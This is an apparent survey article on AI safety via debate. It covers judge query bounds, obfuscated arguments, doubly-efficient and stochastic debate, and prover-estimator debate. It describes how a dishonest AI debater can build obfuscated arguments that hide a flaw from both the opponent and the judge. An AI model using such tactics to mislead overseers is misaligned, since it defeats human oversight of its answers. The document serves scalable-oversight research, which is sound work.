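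The debaters argue about a machine that reads the input with several independently moving heads. At each step one debater reports what all the heads read. The judge secretly picks one head at random and follows only that one, so he has a fixed chance of catching a false report. He repeats the simulation to reduce the error. For four heads and an error of at most 1%, Gezer's formula gives 35 rounds and 70 coin tosses.

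In earlier versions, the judge could get stuck in an endless round if he missed a lie. Gezer lets the opposing debater concede such a round, so the judge can move on to the next one and have another chance to catch a lie.

A judge who has fixed memory and cannot flip coins gains nothing from a debate in which both sides see every message. *Probabilistic verifiers for asymmetric debates* (Demirci, Say and Yakaryılmaz, 2018) cites a theorem that such a judge can decide only regular languages, which are the problems he could solve alone, such as whether the number of 1s is odd. Gezer's judge can do much more, but he reads the whole debate, so the protocol saves memory but requires more reading than the written record does.

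### The barrier from circuit complexity

For many functions the known bounds on DQC are only a few bits apart, but closing the gap by raising the lower bound may be very hard. Suppose someone proved that DQC is at least log n + 6 for some explicit function, meaning one in P or NP. The written record gives an upper bound of log m + 3 for any circuit with m gates, so a circuit for this function would need log m ≥ log n + 3, which means m ≥ 8n. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that this would be a breakthrough, since the best known lower bound on the number of gates for an explicit function is about 5n. Almost all functions need exponentially many gates, but nobody has proved anything close to that for an explicit one.

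This calculation ignores rounding. Take n = 2²⁰, so that log n + 6 is 26. A circuit with 4n + 1 gates needs 23-bit names, so the judge reads 26 bits in the written-record protocol. A lower bound of 26 therefore rules out only circuits with up to 4n gates. Ruling out circuits with up to 8n gates requires a bound of log n + 7.

The best known circuit lower bounds depend on which gates the circuit may use. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite a 5n bound by Iwama and Morizumi, which applies to circuits that may not use XOR or its negation. *Convergent Gate Elimination and Constructive Circuit Lower Bounds* (2026) gives the best known bounds as about 5n without these gates and 3.1n with all two-input gates. According to Yianni and Allahyar's *A (17/7 − o(1))n Circuit Lower Bound for Binary-Encoded 3-SAT* (2026), Mishra and Santhanam have since raised the second bound to 4n − O(log n).

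The record for all two-input gates is the relevant one because the written-record protocol works for circuits with any two-input gates. Checking an XOR gate takes the same three bits as checking an AND gate. After rounding, a DQC bound of log n + 6 would only just beat 4n − O(log n) and would not beat the 5n record for the smaller gate set. A bound of log n + 7 would beat both.

The bounds are even smaller for well-known problems. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a list of conditions, each offering three alternatives, can all hold at once. Yianni and Allahyar prove that, in their encoding, it needs at least about 17n/7 gates, or 2.4n, which improves on the elementary bound of n − 1.

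Larger bounds exist for less explicit functions. Wu and Wang (2026), in *Circuit Lower Bounds for Extended Gate Bases from Subexponential Counting*, report an October 2026 preprint by OpenAI with a bound proportional to n√(log n) for infinitely many input lengths. This bound eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of n. But the function is only known to be computable in exponential time with an NP oracle, so the result does not establish such a bound for a function in P or NP.

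The implication also runs in only one direction, because a function can need very large circuits and still be easy to judge by debate. Most researchers expect 3-SAT to need more than polynomially many gates, yet its DQC is O(log n) because it lies in PSPACE. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether every function in P has a very low DQC or whether studying DQC could lead to new circuit bounds. They find the second possibility more exciting because a modest bound for a single function would be enough.

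### Twenty queries for a million bits

Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that an input of a million bits (n = 10⁶) requires only around 20 queries, "regardless of the computational complexity of the problem being decided". The base-2 logarithm of a million is 19.9, so 20 is the minimum for a function that depends on every bit. An actual protocol requires more queries, and the number depends on the problem. For a circuit of a million gates, the judge must read 23 bits. If the function, or the judge's check in a debate about it, needs n² gates, the judge must read 43 bits to check the written record, or 63 bits if it needs n³ gates. These are still tiny amounts of reading, but for problems outside PSPACE/poly no fixed multiple of log n is enough.

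These bits are also hard to convert into human time. Twenty of the 23 bits only identify the gate to check, such as gate 716,475, so a human judge makes one judgement about the dispute, when he checks that gate. The time this takes depends on the step. Comparing three bits takes seconds, but deciding whether a study has a clear flaw could take a day, and the study's text is much longer than three bits. DQC does not count such questions separately, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues list the use of human judgement as an open problem.

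The judge also has to know what gate 716,475 does and which two values feed into it, and looking this up can take time. The lookup is easy in the ledger, where every step has the same layout, but an irregular circuit would require a table with a million rows.

The compression lemma also requires a known circuit that describes the judge's work, because Alice cannot write a record of that work without one. A person who reads a debate and forms an impression has no such circuit, so neither debater could point to a faulty gate in his reasoning. Brown-Cohen and colleagues raise the same problem for judges that are large language models. The lemma can still help a human judge if a program does the mechanical part of the judging and leaves one step to the person.

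The theorems also assume debaters with unlimited computing power. An honest Alice must be able to compute the true values, and an honest Bob must know where Alice's values are wrong, no matter how few bits the judge reads.

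## Flaws that neither debater can find

So far, Bob has either known where Alice's error is or been able to work it out. If his computing power is limited, he may know that her result is wrong but be unable to find the error. Barnes and colleagues called this the long computation problem in their 2020 write-up and described three cases.

The first example came up in a practice debate in which Barnes played both sides. The question was whether water would squirt further from one of two pipes. She was confident that without friction the water had to squirt equally far from both, because a difference would make a perpetual motion machine possible. But the dishonest debater could appeal to Bernoulli's principle, by which the pressure in a fluid is lower where it flows faster. This seemed to give one pipe a higher pressure, so its water should squirt further. The principle assumes that no energy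 is lost, so friction could not explain the difference. Some step in the argument had to be wrong, but the honest debater could not tell which.

A judge might still find the perpetual motion argument more convincing. Barnes and colleagues did not want to rely on that, because the judge would have to weigh two large arguments against each other. They expected a verdict on one small claim to work better in subjects the judge does not understand.

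In the second case, Bob can show that something exists but can't produce an example, which theorists call a witness. Suppose a hash function turns 257-bit inputs into 256-bit outputs. There are twice as many inputs as outputs, so at least two inputs must have the same hash. Alice denies this. She divides all pairs of inputs into two groups and claims that neither contains a match, then divides whichever group Bob challenges, until one pair is left. If the hash function is good, Bob can't find a matching pair, so he has to pick groups at random and will almost certainly end at a pair that doesn't match.

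The third case changes the earlier debate about prime numbers, in which Bob could count the primes in each half and see which of Alice's figures was wrong. Here the debaters can count exactly only in short ranges and must estimate in longer ones, although they happen to know the total for one long range. Alice claims a total for that range that is 8 too high. Her estimates for the two halves add up to about 8 less than her claim, so she adds 4 to each. Bob has only the same estimates, so neither half looks worse to him than the other.

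Whichever half Bob challenges, Alice does the same again, and her excess shrinks from 4 to 2 to 1. Counts are whole numbers, so an excess of 1 can't be split. From then on, her count is right for one half and 1 too high for the other. If it takes ten halvings to reach a range that the debaters can count, Bob has to guess correctly in each of the last seven, and the probability of that is 1/128. The trick requires good estimates, because with poor ones Alice would claim too much in some ranges and too little in others, which would give Bob more errors to find.

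### The odds of a random descent

Suppose Alice's argument is a tree in which every claim rests on two sub-claims, with 20 levels of splitting. It ends in 2²⁰ leaves, or about a million, each simple enough for the judge to check, and eight of them are false. If Bob picks a branch at random at each level, he reaches a false leaf with probability 8/2²⁰, or 1 in 131,072.

The arrangement of the false leaves does not change the odds. If all eight are under a single claim three levels from the bottom, Bob has to guess correctly 17 times in a row, so his chance is again (1/2)¹⁷, or 1 in 131,072.

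| False leaves among 2²⁰ | Chance that one random descent finds a false leaf | Descents needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,048,576 | About 2.4 million |
| 8 | 1 in 131,072 | About 302,000 |
| 1,024 | 1 in 1,024 | About 2,360 |
| A tenth of all leaves | 1 in 10 | 22 |

Random search therefore works if the argument is small, or if its conclusion can be wrong only when many of its leaves are wrong.

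### Obfuscated arguments

In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano renamed the problem "obfuscated arguments" in *Debate update*. Researchers already knew that the best strategy in a debate could be too hard to compute. Barnes and Christiano observed that a dishonest debater in an ordinary-language debate could often create this situation on purpose, with an argument that looked like an honest one.

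In an obfuscated argument, both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, but neither knows which steps are flawed. Only a few are, and the argument has too many steps to find them by random search. Barnes and Christiano compare this with a long honest argument whose conclusion is true but would also be undermined if a few steps were flawed. The dishonest opponent claims that the argument contains such flaws but that he can't locate them.

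The judge sees much the same thing in both cases, because every step in the honest argument is correct and so is almost every step in the obfuscated one. If eight of 2²⁰ leaves are false, a judge who starts at even odds and finds one random leaf correct should raise his confidence in the argument from 50% to about 50.0002%.

Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a challenge because it is very hard to factor. The debaters disagree about whether it is prime. Bob can show that it isn't, because some tests can prove this without finding a factor. For example, dividing 2⁹⁰ by 91 leaves a remainder of 64. If 91 were prime, the remainder would be 1. So 91 must have smaller factors, but the calculation doesn't reveal that they are 7 and 13.

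Alice picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. She chooses X so that both debaters find the two claims equally plausible. Bob knows that at least one is false. If he could reliably tell which, he could repeat this on smaller and smaller ranges and find a factor in at most 2,048 halvings. Finding a false claim is therefore as hard as factoring the number, even with a proof that factors exist.

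Each of Alice's claims here has one exact meaning, unlike the ambiguous claims about the iceberg. Cross-examination would not help Bob, because her copies could all consistently answer that there is no factor in any range he named. Their answers would commit her to a definite set of claims, at least one of them false, but Bob still couldn't find a false one.

### Hiding a flaw from both sides

Alice doesn't know the factors of RSA-2048 either. This helps her, because the debaters are copies of one model and Bob could probably find any flaw that she could.

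Barnes and Christiano use formal logic to show how Alice can build such an argument for any false claim. In logic, "B implies P" is false only if B is true and P is false. To defend a claim P, Alice picks an unrelated statement B that both debaters consider about 50% likely to be true. She then claims that B implies P, and that if B implies P, then P is true. Together, these two claims establish P.

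| | "B implies P" | "If B implies P, then P" |
|---|---|---|
| P is true | True | True |
| P is false and B is true | False | True |
| P is false and B is false | True | False |

A true claim splits into two true ones, and a false claim splits into one true and one false. If Alice uses a new B for each split, there is exactly one false claim at every level, and nobody knows where it is. After 20 levels, the false claim is one leaf among 2²⁰. Alice only has to extend the branch that Bob chooses, so she writes 20 statements rather than a million leaves.

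This construction shows how an error can stay hidden, but Alice could not yet use it to win a debate, because the truth of the last claim still depends on statements such as B, which the judge can't settle any better than the debaters can. The factoring example doesn't have this weakness, since the judge can check a single possible factor by division.

In an ordinary debate, Alice looks for a sub-claim that is probably true if her answer is right and has an even chance of being true if her answer is wrong. It should sound like something an honest debater would say and be strong enough to support her answer. She then argues that the sub-claim is true and that her answer follows from it. As in bisection, if Bob challenges the inference, he accepts the sub-claim. After many rounds, Alice is either defending something true or has collected enough false premises to make her false claim easy to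 defend.

### How cheap these arguments are

Barnes and Christiano report that they could construct such arguments for all the physics questions they had been studying. They published examples about the iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. In the early splits of each argument, they were unsure which half contained the mistake.

A commenter asked whether the team had shown the arguments to other experts to see if they could find the flaws, but the team had not done so systematically. In an interview with Filan (2021), Barnes said that the team had "eyeballed" a number of these arguments and had not robustly shown by experiment that the method works. She thought a debater could become good at it with practice, and she expected it to be easier in subjects she didn't know. In mechanics, she might notice that an argument about forces was suspiciously complicated when one about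 energy would be simpler, but in quantum physics she would have no idea what a reasonable approach looked like.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) describe this evidence more confidently in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, writing that obfuscation "emerged naturally" in the earlier experiments and that training may tend towards it in some settings. The experiments support only the weaker claim that a few skilled people wrote arguments whose flaws they saw no easy way to find.

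The factoring example proves that obfuscation can take little work. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that Alice can divide the possible factors into many intervals and claim that none contains a factor. For a product of two primes, at most two of these claims are false. Alice can make them with almost no work, while Bob may have to check every interval.

It is less clear how many subjects resemble factoring. One commenter pointed out that Alice has to spread the possible error over many leaves, and suggested that this may often be recognizably difficult. For example, if she lied about how to translate a language, she might soon contradict herself. A reply distinguished a weaker form of obfuscation, common in tasks such as finding the best product of some kind. Alice offers the best answer she has found so far, knowing that a longer search might find a better one. Bob can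 then win if he gets more computing time. Factoring is harder because there is a very wide gap between having nothing and having a factor, so a little extra time does not help.

### When the honest debater has a short argument

Bob can get around this problem if he has a short argument of his own. The proof that RSA-2048 is not prime is short enough for the judge to check every step, so if Alice claims it contains a mistake, the judge can see that it doesn't. Bob can also argue that a mistake in a short proof would be much easier to find than a factor of a 617-digit number, so failing to find one is stronger evidence that none exists. For these reasons, Barnes and Christiano don't expect RSA-2048 itself to cause trouble in a debate.

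They think many other questions lack such an argument, and that experts can be justifiably 90% confident in an answer far more often than they can write out an argument for it that a layperson could check. They began writing out two honest arguments for physics questions, and each had about 30 claims with less than half of its tree complete.

If an argument has 30 claims, each with an independent 98% chance of being true, the chance that all are true is only 55%. For a 90% chance, each claim needs a probability of about 99.6%. Alice can therefore cast doubt on a true conclusion by disputing every claim a little. In the honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano examined, the debaters' probabilities for a final claim were never further apart than about 100% and 96%. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano considered unreasonable.

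Knowledge from experience is especially hard to defend. Barnes gave Filan the example of a debater who has solved many physics problems and found that reasoning about energy works better than reasoning about forces. In principle, the debaters could bisect this claim by arguing about how well the method worked on the first and second halves of the examples. But a trained model usually has no record of the examples that formed its habit, so it can't identify which half of a false claim is wrong.

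### What to do with an unrefuted argument

Under the 2020 rules of Barnes and colleagues, the judge treats an argument as correct if the opponent can't show a flaw, so Alice wins with an obfuscated argument. The judge can't instead reject every long argument that the opponent calls flawed, because Bob would then lose whenever his own argument was long.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) describes Alice forcing a draw, in which the judge declares neither side the winner. Barnes told Filan that draws worried the team as much as losses did, since a method that usually ends in a draw is unusable. If a model earned the same reward for a false answer as for a true one, training would not favor the true answer.

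A more selective rule would reject only arguments that a few errors could overturn. Li and colleagues give the example of a claim that counts as true if most of the relevant published papers are correct and support it. Suppose Alice says that two thirds of them do. If the claim is false, at most half do, so at least a quarter of the papers she counts in her favour are misreported. Bob then has at least a one in four chance of finding an error by checking one of those papers at random. If she instead says that 50 papers out of 99 support the claim, a single false one could decide the result, and Bob might have to check all 50. Their protocol lets Bob win in this second case by showing that Alice's argument is too fragile.

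The drawback is that some true claims lose. If exactly 50 of the 99 papers support the claim, Alice must find a sturdier argument or lose. Prover-estimator debate, in which Bob assigns probabilities to Alice's sub-claims, has the same problem. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this drawback because their protocol can't distinguish true fragile arguments from false ones, and they would rather reject both.

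### Writing out the whole argument

A commenter on the December 2020 post suggested that each debater first write a complete argument in language the judge understands. The opponent could then quote any contradictory or unsupported passage. As in the written-record protocol, Bob would not have to guess where to look. Someone replied that debate would probably work much like this in practice, but only for arguments short enough to write down.

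Suppose an AI system solves a problem in 1,000 steps that only another AI system can judge, and each step expands into 1,000 steps that a person can judge. The full argument then has a million steps. If Bob knew which of the original 1,000 was wrong, Alice would need to expand only that one, and the debate would cover about 2,000 steps. In an obfuscated argument, Bob can't tell which step is wrong, so the debate can't be shortened this way. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* raises a worse case, in which a model answers quickly using shortcuts learned in training, but an argument that people could check would be as long as the entire training data.

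Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters can only do polynomial-time work, the judge can trust only conclusions in MA. MA is the class of problems whose "yes" answers have polynomial-length proofs that a judge can check in polynomial time, using coin tosses if needed. It contains NP and lies inside PSPACE, so it falls well short of the NEXP result for debaters with unlimited power. They add that an elaborate debate is unnecessary if there is enough computing power to check the complete argument, because a model trained to imitate a human checker could read all of it. Doubly-efficient debate also requires a complete written argument, which for a programmer would mean documenting how and why every piece of the code works.

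### Exposing the tactic itself

Another suggestion was that Bob should start a debate about whether Alice's argument is obfuscated. Barnes and Christiano's team thought this was the obvious next step but doubted that Bob could prove his case. He might object because he has worked on many physics problems and her approach feels messy to him. The judge can't check that feeling, and banning long, complicated arguments would also exclude honest ones. An argument that shows no sign of trouble can also be wrong, since mathematicians have sometimes accepted incorrect proofs for years.

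Bob might instead test whether Alice can answer the kind of question her argument depends on. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* proposes that he make up a similar question with a secret solution, called a trapdoor. In the factoring debate, he can multiply two large primes and ask a fresh copy of Alice whether the product has a factor in a certain range. If the copy says no, he reveals the factor.

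Bob must be able to make test questions that the copy can't tell from real ones. This is easy if the question is which input produces a given hash, because he can choose an input and hash it. If the question is which input produces a hash that starts with 100 zeros, he would have to search for one himself, which would take about 2¹⁰⁰ attempts. A commenter asked why the copy couldn't say that it didn't know. That answer would count against Alice only if the test question and the real one were related in difficulty, and the researchers did not know how to state this condition usefully.

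Barnes described to Filan a method called imitative generalization for handling knowledge learned from examples. Debaters using it would not have to defend a heuristic each time they relied on one. The system would search for written rules that people find plausible and that help them label known examples correctly. If every husky in a set of training photographs stands in snow, "huskies look like wolves" and "huskies appear in snow" may fit the photographs equally well, but people would find the first rule more plausible. Barnes said the team had no version that seemed likely to work. The main difficulty was finding rules that people could understand and that a computer could improve as easily as it trains a neural network.

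## Keeping the honest debater's work small

Bob loses to an obfuscated argument because he doesn't have enough computing power to check all of it. One response is to restrict debate to computations that he can run from start to finish. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen et al., released in 2023 and presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2024) takes this approach. The original debate proposal gave both debaters unlimited computing power. Under that assumption, a set of rules could count as sound even if an honest debater could win only by searching every possible solution.

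A debate is doubly efficient if it is cheap for both the judge and the honest debater. The definition uses three numbers: the running time of the honest debaters, the running time of the judge, and the number of questions the judge puts to the oracle, which stands for human judgement. Alice argues that the answer is yes and Bob argues that it is no. For some fixed c above 1/2 and s below 1/2, the protocol must meet two conditions:

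- If the answer is yes, an honest Alice wins with probability at least c against every possible opponent.
- If the answer is no, Alice wins with probability at most s against an honest Bob, whatever she does.

If nothing in the computation is random, c is 1 and s is 0, so the honest debater always wins. The judge's time may grow only linearly with the input and with the length of a single question, and the number of questions should ideally be constant. The honest debater's time must be polynomial in the input length, while the dishonest debater may use unlimited time. These requirements are one way to make precise the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

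Halving a computation of 2ⁿ steps fails this test, because an honest Alice can't reach the first midpoint in polynomial time.

### From halving to a written record

The simplest protocol in the paper is ordinary halving, in which the judge also checks that each of the O(log T) midpoint states has a valid form. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that this takes O(T log T) time for the honest debater, O(S log T) time for the judge, and O(1) oracle queries. The debater needs the extra factor of log T to track which memory cell the program is using, since a cell's address takes about log T bits.

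Halving needs only a constant number of human judgements, as long as a program can check the form of the states. If a person had to approve each midpoint, the number would grow with log T. In either case, the judge reads log T whole states.

The written-record protocol removes most of this reading. The judge reads only the places in Alice's transcript that the disputed step uses, and he puts at most one question to human judgement. If a question is at most l bits long, he needs O(l log T) time, however long the states are. Suppose there are 2²⁰ steps, each state has a million bits and a question has 1,000. The judge reads about 20 million bits with halving, but only about 21,000 with the record, since he reads 1,000 bits and their 20-bit addresses.

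Unlimited computing power doesn't help a dishonest Alice here, because Bob only has to run the program once and name the first place where her transcript differs from his. In the ledger, he does 1,024 additions no matter how long Alice spent choosing where to put her error.

Bob must also predict the oracle's answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that assuming very accurate predictions may attribute too much power to AI systems, and they ask whether approximate predictions would be enough. Once the system is in use after training, the debate still runs but nobody consults people. The user trusts Alice's output as long as Bob raises no objection, so the protection depends on Bob still objecting when he should.

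### Tossing coins together

People often disagree about whether a study has a clear flaw. To model this, Brown-Cohen and colleagues let the oracle answer "yes" to each question with some probability, as if the judge had asked a randomly chosen person for an opinion. The program may also contain random steps.

This brings back the problem of the 1,024 heads in a row, where Alice chose an extremely unlikely run in which the rules permitted every step. The debaters can prevent it by producing the randomness together. For each bit of the transcript, they do the following:

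1. Alice states a probability p that the bit is 1, given what the transcript says so far.
2. Isolated copies of the two debaters each pick a number between 0 and 1, without seeing the other's number. The debaters add the two numbers and drop any whole part.
3. If the result is at most p, Alice writes a 1. Otherwise she writes a 0.
4. Bob either accepts this or stops the debate. If he stops it, the judge runs that step many times and compares the share of 1s with p.

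If Bob never stops the debate, the last bit decides it. Suppose p is 0.75 and the numbers are 0.62 and 0.81. They add up to 1.43, and dropping the whole number leaves 0.43, which is below p, so Alice writes a 1. If either number is uniformly random and independent of the other, the remainder is uniformly random too, so one honest debater is enough to ensure that the correct bit is 1 with probability p. If Alice could see Bob's 0.81 first, she could pick 0.10 to get 0.91, which is above p, and force a 0.

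Alice can no longer choose a run of heads, but the debate now takes a round for every step instead of the log T rounds that halving takes.

### How small errors build up

Alice can still misstate each probability by an amount too small to detect. Suppose a program asks 1,000 questions that everyone would answer no, and Alice claims that each has a 0.1% chance of a yes. If the program reports whether the number of yes answers is odd, the true output is always no. With Alice's probabilities, it is yes about 43% of the time. If the program instead reports the answer to one randomly chosen question, her false claims raise the chance of a yes from 0 to only 0.1%.

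Brown-Cohen and colleagues make a similar comparison between the mean of many answers and whether the number of yes answers is odd. They argue that if tiny errors in the answers can change the outcome, it is hardly meaningful to ask for that outcome, even with real human data. Their theorem therefore requires a Lipschitz condition, which limits how strongly a program reacts to small changes. A program M is K-Lipschitz at an oracle O if, for any other oracle O′,

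supₓ |P[M^O(x) = 1] − P[M^O′(x) = 1]| < K · sup_z |P[O(z) = 1] − P[O′(z) = 1]|

Here x is an input, z is a question to the oracle, and "sup" means the largest value of the difference. If no question's probability changes by more than one percentage point, the probability of a final yes changes by less than K points. Every T-step program meets the condition for some K proportional to T.

For a K-Lipschitz program, the honest debater needs O(K²T log T) time, and the judge needs O(K² + l log T) time and O(K²) oracle queries. The honest debater wins with probability at least 3/5. Repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict raises this probability. After 101 independent debates, the majority verdict would be wrong about 2% of the time.

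The number of human judgements is therefore constant only if K stays fixed as T grows. The theorem still reduces the judge's work whenever K grows more slowly than √T. In their conference slides, Brown-Cohen and colleagues informally state the result as O(1) human judgements for any probabilistic algorithm, without the condition that K stays fixed.

### What the constant amounts to

In the review of studies on caffeine and learning, Alice leaves out one study, claiming that a person would find a clear flaw in it with probability 75%, and Bob objects. Brown-Cohen and colleagues set d to 150K, rounded up, and have the judge collect 192 · d² · ln 100 answers from human raters. The judge sides with Bob if the share of raters who find a flaw differs from Alice's 75% by at least 1/(4d).

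For K = 1, d is 150. The judge collects about 19.9 million answers to this one question, and Alice wins only if between 74.83% and 75.17% of them report a flaw.

| Error in Alice's probability, for K = 1 | What happens if Bob is honest |
|---|---|
| Less than 0.25 percentage points | Bob almost never objects |
| From 0.25 to 0.5 points | Bob may object, and if he does, he wins with probability above 98% |
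| 0.5 points or more | Bob almost always objects, and he then wins with probability above 98% |

Any error that Bob is likely to miss is smaller than 1/d. The debate then behaves like the original program with a slightly different oracle, and the Lipschitz condition limits the effect on the final probability to K/d, which is at most 1/150. An honest Alice has similar protection against false complaints, because her estimates are nearly always close enough to pass the judge's test.

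The honest debaters must also do a lot of work. They estimate each probability by sampling the oracle, which in practice means predicting individual people's answers. For K = 1 and 1,024 steps, the formula requires about 50 million samples per step. A model that could state accurate probabilities directly would not need these samples, but the oracle in the theorem gives only yes-or-no answers.

K can be large even for simple programs. The values below follow from the definition, and the last column from the sampling formula.

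| Program | Approximate K | Answers the judge collects |
|---|---|---|
| Report the answer to one of 1,000 questions, chosen at random | 1 | 20 million |
| Take a majority vote of 99 people, when 90% of people agree | 2 | 80 million |
| Take a majority vote of 99 people, when people are almost evenly split | 8 | 1.3 billion |
| Approve a contract if one reader accepts each of its 1,000 passages | Up to 1,000 | Up to 20 trillion |
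| Report whether the number of yes answers to 1,000 questions is odd | Up to 1,000 | Up to 20 trillion |

The protocol without randomness handles the contract well because Bob points to the bad passage and one person judges it. With random readers, the program itself becomes unreliable. If each reader wrongly objects to 1% of sound passages, a contract with 1,000 sound passages has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of approval.

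A vote among 99 readers on each passage would fix this, bringing K below 4 if 90% of readers would judge each passage correctly. But the program would then contain 99,000 human judgements, and the formula for K = 4 requires the judge to collect about 320 million, far more than asking every question would take. With these constants, the theorem's protocol reduces the number of human judgements only for programs that contain many millions of them.

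Better constants would reduce the number of answers needed, but a sensitive program will still need many, because estimating a probability to within about 1/K generally takes a number of samples proportional to K². Irving and his co-authors also wrote the proof of this theorem in Lean 4, a language that lets a computer check each step. That version uses different constants, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues advise readers to trust if in doubt.

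*Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization* describes a computer-checked proof that the protocol is correct. The proof counts only oracle queries as time and leaves out memory use. It takes the random numbers from an outside source, so it does not cover the joint coin toss. Irving (2023) announced the formalization in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, where he called the theorem fairly simple and the paper "just a baby step".

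### When Alice must find the solution herself

So far, the program has been part of the question. Often, though, someone wants an AI system to find a solution, and the program only checks it. In an example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, a researcher asks whether caffeine improves learning and leaves the choice of method to the AI. Alice has to produce a witness, which is a proposed solution that the program can check. Here the witness consists of a plan for answering the question and a step-by-step justification of the plan. The program confirms that each step of the justification is clearly correct and then carries out the plan.

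Alice writes down the witness, and the debaters argue about the program's run on it. If the program is not random, they use the written record, and the judge still needs O(l log T) time and O(1) oracle queries. If it is random, they use the joint coin toss, and the cost depends on K as before. (The paper gives the debater's time in the first case as O(T), but the proof relies on the earlier theorem, which gives O(T log T).)

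These bounds apply when an honest Alice already has a valid witness, so they don't include the work of finding one, which may be far greater than the work of checking it. For example, it is easy to check an exam timetable for clashes, but it can be very hard to find one without any. If such a timetable exists and Alice can't find it, she loses even though "yes" is the right answer.

Bob's task is easier. If no valid witness exists, whatever Alice writes will fail the check, so he only has to run the checking program on it and find a false step. He doesn't need to prove that every other witness would fail too.

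### The computation must be short enough to run

The honest debater must be able to run the whole computation. If a conclusion rests on q sub-claims, each of which rests on q more, and so on for d levels, the argument has q^d claims at the bottom. With q = 10, that is a million claims when d = 6 and a trillion when d = 12. The judge may look at only one, but an honest Alice still has to write them all out, and Bob has to check them until he finds a false one. Their work is on the order of q^d.

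Following one branch would take much less work. With ten sub-claims at each of 12 levels, the debaters would discuss only 120 claims. But Bob would have to know which branch contains the error, and in an obfuscated argument he can't tell which one does. Doubly-efficient debate avoids this problem by making him search the whole tree, so it doesn't help when the tree is too large to search.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* uses the extended Church–Turing thesis to argue that any AI computation can be broken into steps that people can judge. The thesis is the hypothesis that a Turing machine can simulate any computation with at most a polynomial slowdown. Human judgement is a computation too, so on this hypothesis a version with human-judgeable steps is at most polynomially longer than the AI's version. The post acknowledges that a polynomial slowdown can still be impractical. If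 the human-judgeable version takes the cube of the number of steps, a million steps become 10¹⁸.

The post adds a second oracle for the AI's own heuristics. This oracle can answer every question the human oracle can, and some others, but it can also return "I don't know". For each answer it gives, there is a longer program that reaches the same answer through steps a human can judge. But Alice can still build an obfuscated argument in this model by claiming answers to questions for which even the second oracle returns "I don't know".

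Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open whether a model exists between these two, in which the honest debater always has an efficient strategy but nobody has to write out a full transcript that a human could judge. For this purpose, they later proposed prover-estimator debate, which relies on arguments that break down into stable parts.

### Suitable tasks and objections

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes two kinds of suitable task. The AI can carry out instructions written in ordinary language, such as the steps of the caffeine review, or find a solution that can be checked by following such instructions. In both, the AI must be able to write out its reasoning in enough detail that people could judge all of it, given enough time.

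The post also uses the drafting of laws as an example, citing Robert Caro's biography of Robert Moses. Moses, a New York official who never held elected office, gained enormous power through a few phrases he had placed in laws. The legislators who voted for the laws did not notice what the phrases did. Expert lawyers would need a great deal of time to check one AI-written law for such phrases. The post suggests having an equally skilled "anti-Robert Moses" look for them, so that the lawyers only need to judge the disputed passages.

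Debate helps only if a full check by people would give a good result. Irving describes these models as assuming a checking program that takes a lot of work to run but would give a safe answer if someone ran it in full. Debate reduces the work but does not make the check more reliable. If expert lawyers would all miss a dangerous phrase, an honest debate modelled on their judgement would miss it too.

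Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, doubt that debate's requirements are realistic, since it needs two AI systems with the same computational abilities, proper incentives to debate, and a truthful system on one side. The point about equal abilities has less force against doubly-efficient debate, where the honest debater can be much weaker than the opponent as long as it can run the computation and predict human answers. The concern about truthfulness remains, because the theorems show that an honest strategy would win with a reasonable amount of work but don't show that training will find it.

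Chen and colleagues propose using a single AI system for robust computations, meaning those whose output stays the same when a small share of oracle answers are wrong. The judge can then check a random sample of answers. In one of their protocols, which assumes that the AI can't break certain cryptography, the number of oracle queries is proportional to 1/ε, where ε is the share of answers that can change without affecting the output. If at least 1% of the answers must be wrong to reverse the output, 300 random checks have about a 95% chance of finding an error when the output has been reversed.

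A contract that a single misplaced comma can invalidate is not robust in this sense. If one of its 1,000 passages is bad, checking 300 at random finds it only 30% of the time. Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no single-prover method works for every computation with an oracle. If the output depends on every oracle answer being right, the judge has to check them all.

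They suggest making tasks more robust by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. For the contract, this would protect against careless readers but would not make a single bad passage easy to find by sampling. With 99 readers for each passage, changing 50 of the 99,000 answers could turn a unanimous rejection of the bad passage into an approval. The judge would need about 6,000 random checks for a 95% chance of finding a changed answer. Without the extra readers, he could have checked all 1,000 passages instead. An honest Bob who knows which passage is bad can point to it.

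## Steps that rest on human judgement

In doubly-efficient debate, Bob has to check the whole argument himself, including all q^d leaves of a tree in which each claim splits into q sub-claims, over d levels. In two later protocols, which handle arguments too large to check this way, the debaters follow one branch of the tree and a person judges only the leaf at its end.

Everyone agrees beforehand on a rule for deciding whether a claim is true from the answers to its sub-claims. Under the strictest rule, a claim holds only if all its sub-claims do. Halving the ledger uses this rule with q = 2, because the steps from 0 to 1,024 are all correct only if the steps in both halves are. Under a majority rule, a drug might count as effective if more than half of 99 published studies are sound and support it. Alice splits only the claims that the debate reaches, so nobody has to write out the whole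 tree.

### Prover-estimator debate

When Bob has to choose which sub-claim to challenge, he loses to an obfuscated argument because he can't tell which one is false. Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in June 2025, gives this choice to Alice. Bob only estimates how likely the sub-claims are to be true. The debate goes as follows:

1. Alice claims that the answer is yes or no, and Bob states the probability of a yes.
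2. Alice says whether Bob's latest probability is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into q sub-claims.
3. Bob assigns a probability to every combination of true and false sub-claims. For two sub-claims there are four combinations.
4. A trusted random draw picks one combination according to Bob's probabilities, and the agreed rule turns it into a yes or no for the claim. Alice gains if this result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she named, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
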